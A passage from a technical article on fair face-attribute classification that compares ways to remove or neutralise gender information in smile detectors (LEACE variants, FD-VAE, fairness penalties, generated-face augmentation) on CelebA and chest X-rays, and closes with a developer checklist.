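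Another method in the same experiment made the leak worse. It uses each patient's true label to subtract the average difference between patients with and without a tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC of a neural-network attack rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with another medical encoder. EleutherAI describes this danger for the label-based variant of LEACE.

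### Giving the shared information its own place

All of these methods edit a finished representation. Park, Hwang and colleagues, in *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment*, trained a new one in 2021. Their method, FD-VAE, is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It divides 60 numbers equally among three parts:

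- The target part should reveal the target but not gender.
- The protected part should reveal gender but not the target.
- The mutual part should hold whatever relates to both.

Classifiers reward the target and protected parts for containing information about their own attributes. Adversaries penalize each part for containing information about the other attribute, which pushes shared information out of both. The network still needs that information to reconstruct the image, so it moves to the mutual part. A further penalty keeps the three parts statistically independent.

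The final classifier discards the protected part. It passes the mutual part through one more layer, trained with an adversary to keep target information and drop gender, then adds the result to the target part. FD-VAE therefore still removes shared information, but at a later stage.

Park and colleagues tested the method on CelebA with "attractive" as the target. The table gives the difference between men and women in how often attractive faces are recognized as attractive, and the average of that difference and the corresponding difference for unattractive faces.

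| Method | Accuracy | Difference, attractive | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 70.6% | 27.2 points | 28.7 points |
| Adversarial removal | 64.5% | 7.6 points | 10.7 points |
| FD-VAE, mutual part discarded | 60.3% | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |
| FD-VAE, mutual part unfiltered | 67.1% | 19.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Complete FD-VAE | 64.1% | 1.3 points | 4.9 points |

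Discarding the mutual part lowered accuracy the most, and using it unfiltered brought back most of the unfairness. The filter kept 3.8 of the 6.8 points of accuracy that the mutual part could add. The complete method was much fairer than adversarial removal, with almost the same accuracy.

All of these accuracies are low. The uncorrected classifier in Liu, Zong and colleagues' 2025 fairness experiments reached 80.1% on "attractive", so compressing each face to 60 numbers may have lost more target information than removing gender did. The separation was also imperfect, because a classifier identified gender correctly for 63.0% of faces from the target part and only 67.3% from the protected part. Park and colleagues did not test smiling, and they report each method's fairest result, which may make the differences between methods larger than a developer would see in practice.

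### Penalizing unfair predictions

A developer who only needs fair predictions does not have to remove gender from the representation at all. Hänel, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Fairness of Visual Attribute Predictors*, trained smile detectors on CelebA to minimize

classification loss + λ × fairness penalty

and compared penalties for demographic parity and equalized odds. With Ŷ for the prediction, the simplest versions are

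parity: sum of [ P(Ŷ = a | A = b) − P(Ŷ = a) ]²

equalized odds: sum of [ P(Ŷ = a | Y = b, A = c) − P(Ŷ = a | Y = b) ]²

The sums run over all values of a, b and c. The parity penalty compares the predictions for men and women with the overall average. The equalized-odds penalty makes the same comparison separately for smiling and unsmiling faces. The training program estimates the probabilities from each small batch of images. The researchers also tried versions that use mutual information to measure the same violations.

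The equalized-odds penalty above improved every fairness measure in the experiment without reducing accuracy. Its mutual-information version lowered accuracy slightly, to 89.9%. The two parity penalties also lowered accuracy slightly, to 89.9% and 90.1%, and improved only the parity measures. Accuracy in this experiment therefore differed little between the equalized-odds and parity penalties.

The difference is clearer for people with the same expression. The smile probabilities of men and women with the same true label differed by about 4 to 6 percentage points with the parity penalties and by about 1 point with the mutual-information penalty for equalized odds (converted from the reported violations).

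These figures describe the detector's probabilities, and its final decisions may be less fair. Hänel and colleagues show that a detector can reduce a fairness penalty by moving all its probabilities closer to 0.5, without changing any decision. This seems to have happened here, because with the mutual-information penalty for equalized odds, the average smile probabilities for men and women were only about 3 points apart. A detector that is right for 90% of faces and satisfies equalized odds must report smiles for men and women at rates about 10 points apart. But if it gave smiling faces a probability of 0.6 and unsmiling ones 0.4, the average probabilities would differ by only 2.6 points.

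A developer using such a penalty should therefore measure fairness on the detector's decisions, at the threshold that the product will use.

### Training on generated faces

Image generators can supply the combinations that are rare in a dataset. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* generates pairs of faces that should differ in gender but not in the target. Each face starts as a random list of numbers z. If w_g and w_t are the directions for gender and target, each of length 1, the list for the second face is

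z' = z − 2 × (gender score of z) / (1 − (w_g · w_t)²) × [ w_g − (w_g · w_t) w_t ]

The square brackets contain the gender direction without the part it shares with the target direction, so the edit leaves a linear smile score unchanged. The factor in front flips the sign of the gender score without changing its size.

*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* adds 160,000 such pairs of generated images to the 162,770 training images from CelebA. Smiling and gender are independent by design in the generated images but not in the real ones, so the association gap for smiling in the combined data would be about a third of its original size. Classifiers trained on the combined data were fairer on average than ordinary ones, with comparable precision.

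The method gives both faces in a pair the label that an ordinary classifier assigns to the original. This is risky for smiles because Doubinsky and colleagues found that a gender edit slightly lowered the smile score even with the same kind of correction. If an edit removes a faint smile, the edited face has the wrong label.

*Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, by Zhang, He and colleagues, finds a gender direction without using gender labels. It exploits the fault White noticed: a smile direction learned from unbalanced data also changes gender. Zhang, He and colleagues learn two smile directions with different amounts of regularization, which contain different amounts of gender. For example, if the directions are s + 0.1 g and s + 0.5 g, where s changes the smile and g changes gender, subtracting the first from the second leaves 0.4 g, which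 changes only gender.

In practice, the two directions need different weights for the smile to cancel. The researchers try many combinations of weights and keep one that leaves the smile unchanged, according to a person or a general image model. They then make two versions of every training face, moved by random amounts in opposite directions, and train a network to describe both in the same way.

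Zhang and colleagues report that this made classifiers fairer without making them less accurate than competing methods. But the network learns to ignore whatever the edit changes, including part of the smile if the direction still contains some. The method may also work less well when gender and smiling are only weakly associated, because the smile direction contains little gender to extract.

### An order of checks

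A developer who is considering removal can find out most of what matters before choosing a method.

1. Measure the association gap on photographs like those the detector will see in use, and compare it with the gap in the training data. Count the images in each of the four gender-by-smile groups as well. He and colleagues required at least 50 in each group to fit their methods and 100 in each group for testing, but the chest X-rays suggest that about 100 can be too few for reliable removal within a group.

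2. Estimate the loss. For demographic parity, the smallest possible overall error is the size of the gap times the share of the smaller gender group. For linear removal, the cross-group formula gives an estimate in advance. It was less accurate on the chest X-rays than in CelebA, predicting a cross-group loss of 0.146 when the actual loss was 0.128.

3. Choose the criterion according to the purpose. If men and women have to receive positive predictions at equal rates, the developer has to accept the errors that parity forces. If the aim is to recognize smiles equally well in both groups, an equalized-odds penalty fits better and does not require removing gender. TC-LEACE suits a developer who wants to share representations for smile detection while limiting what else they reveal about gender, at least to linear classifiers.

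4. Test smiling men, unsmiling men, smiling women and unsmiling women separately, before and after removal. Zhang and colleagues show how much an overall figure can hide. They trained an ordinary classifier on a sample in which 90% of the images were smiling women or unsmiling men. It was right about 95.4% of the smiling women and 98.6% of the unsmiling men, but only 81.7% of the unsmiling women and 70.1% of the smiling men. In a test set of 20,000 CelebA faces, about 3,400 would be smiling men, enough to measure a recognition rate near 90% to within about one percentage point.

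If privacy matters, the developer should also train neural-network attackers to predict gender separately among smiling and unsmiling faces. An AUROC well above 0.5 in either group means that the representation reveals more about gender than the smile does. This can be true even when an attack on all faces together has an AUROC below 0.565.
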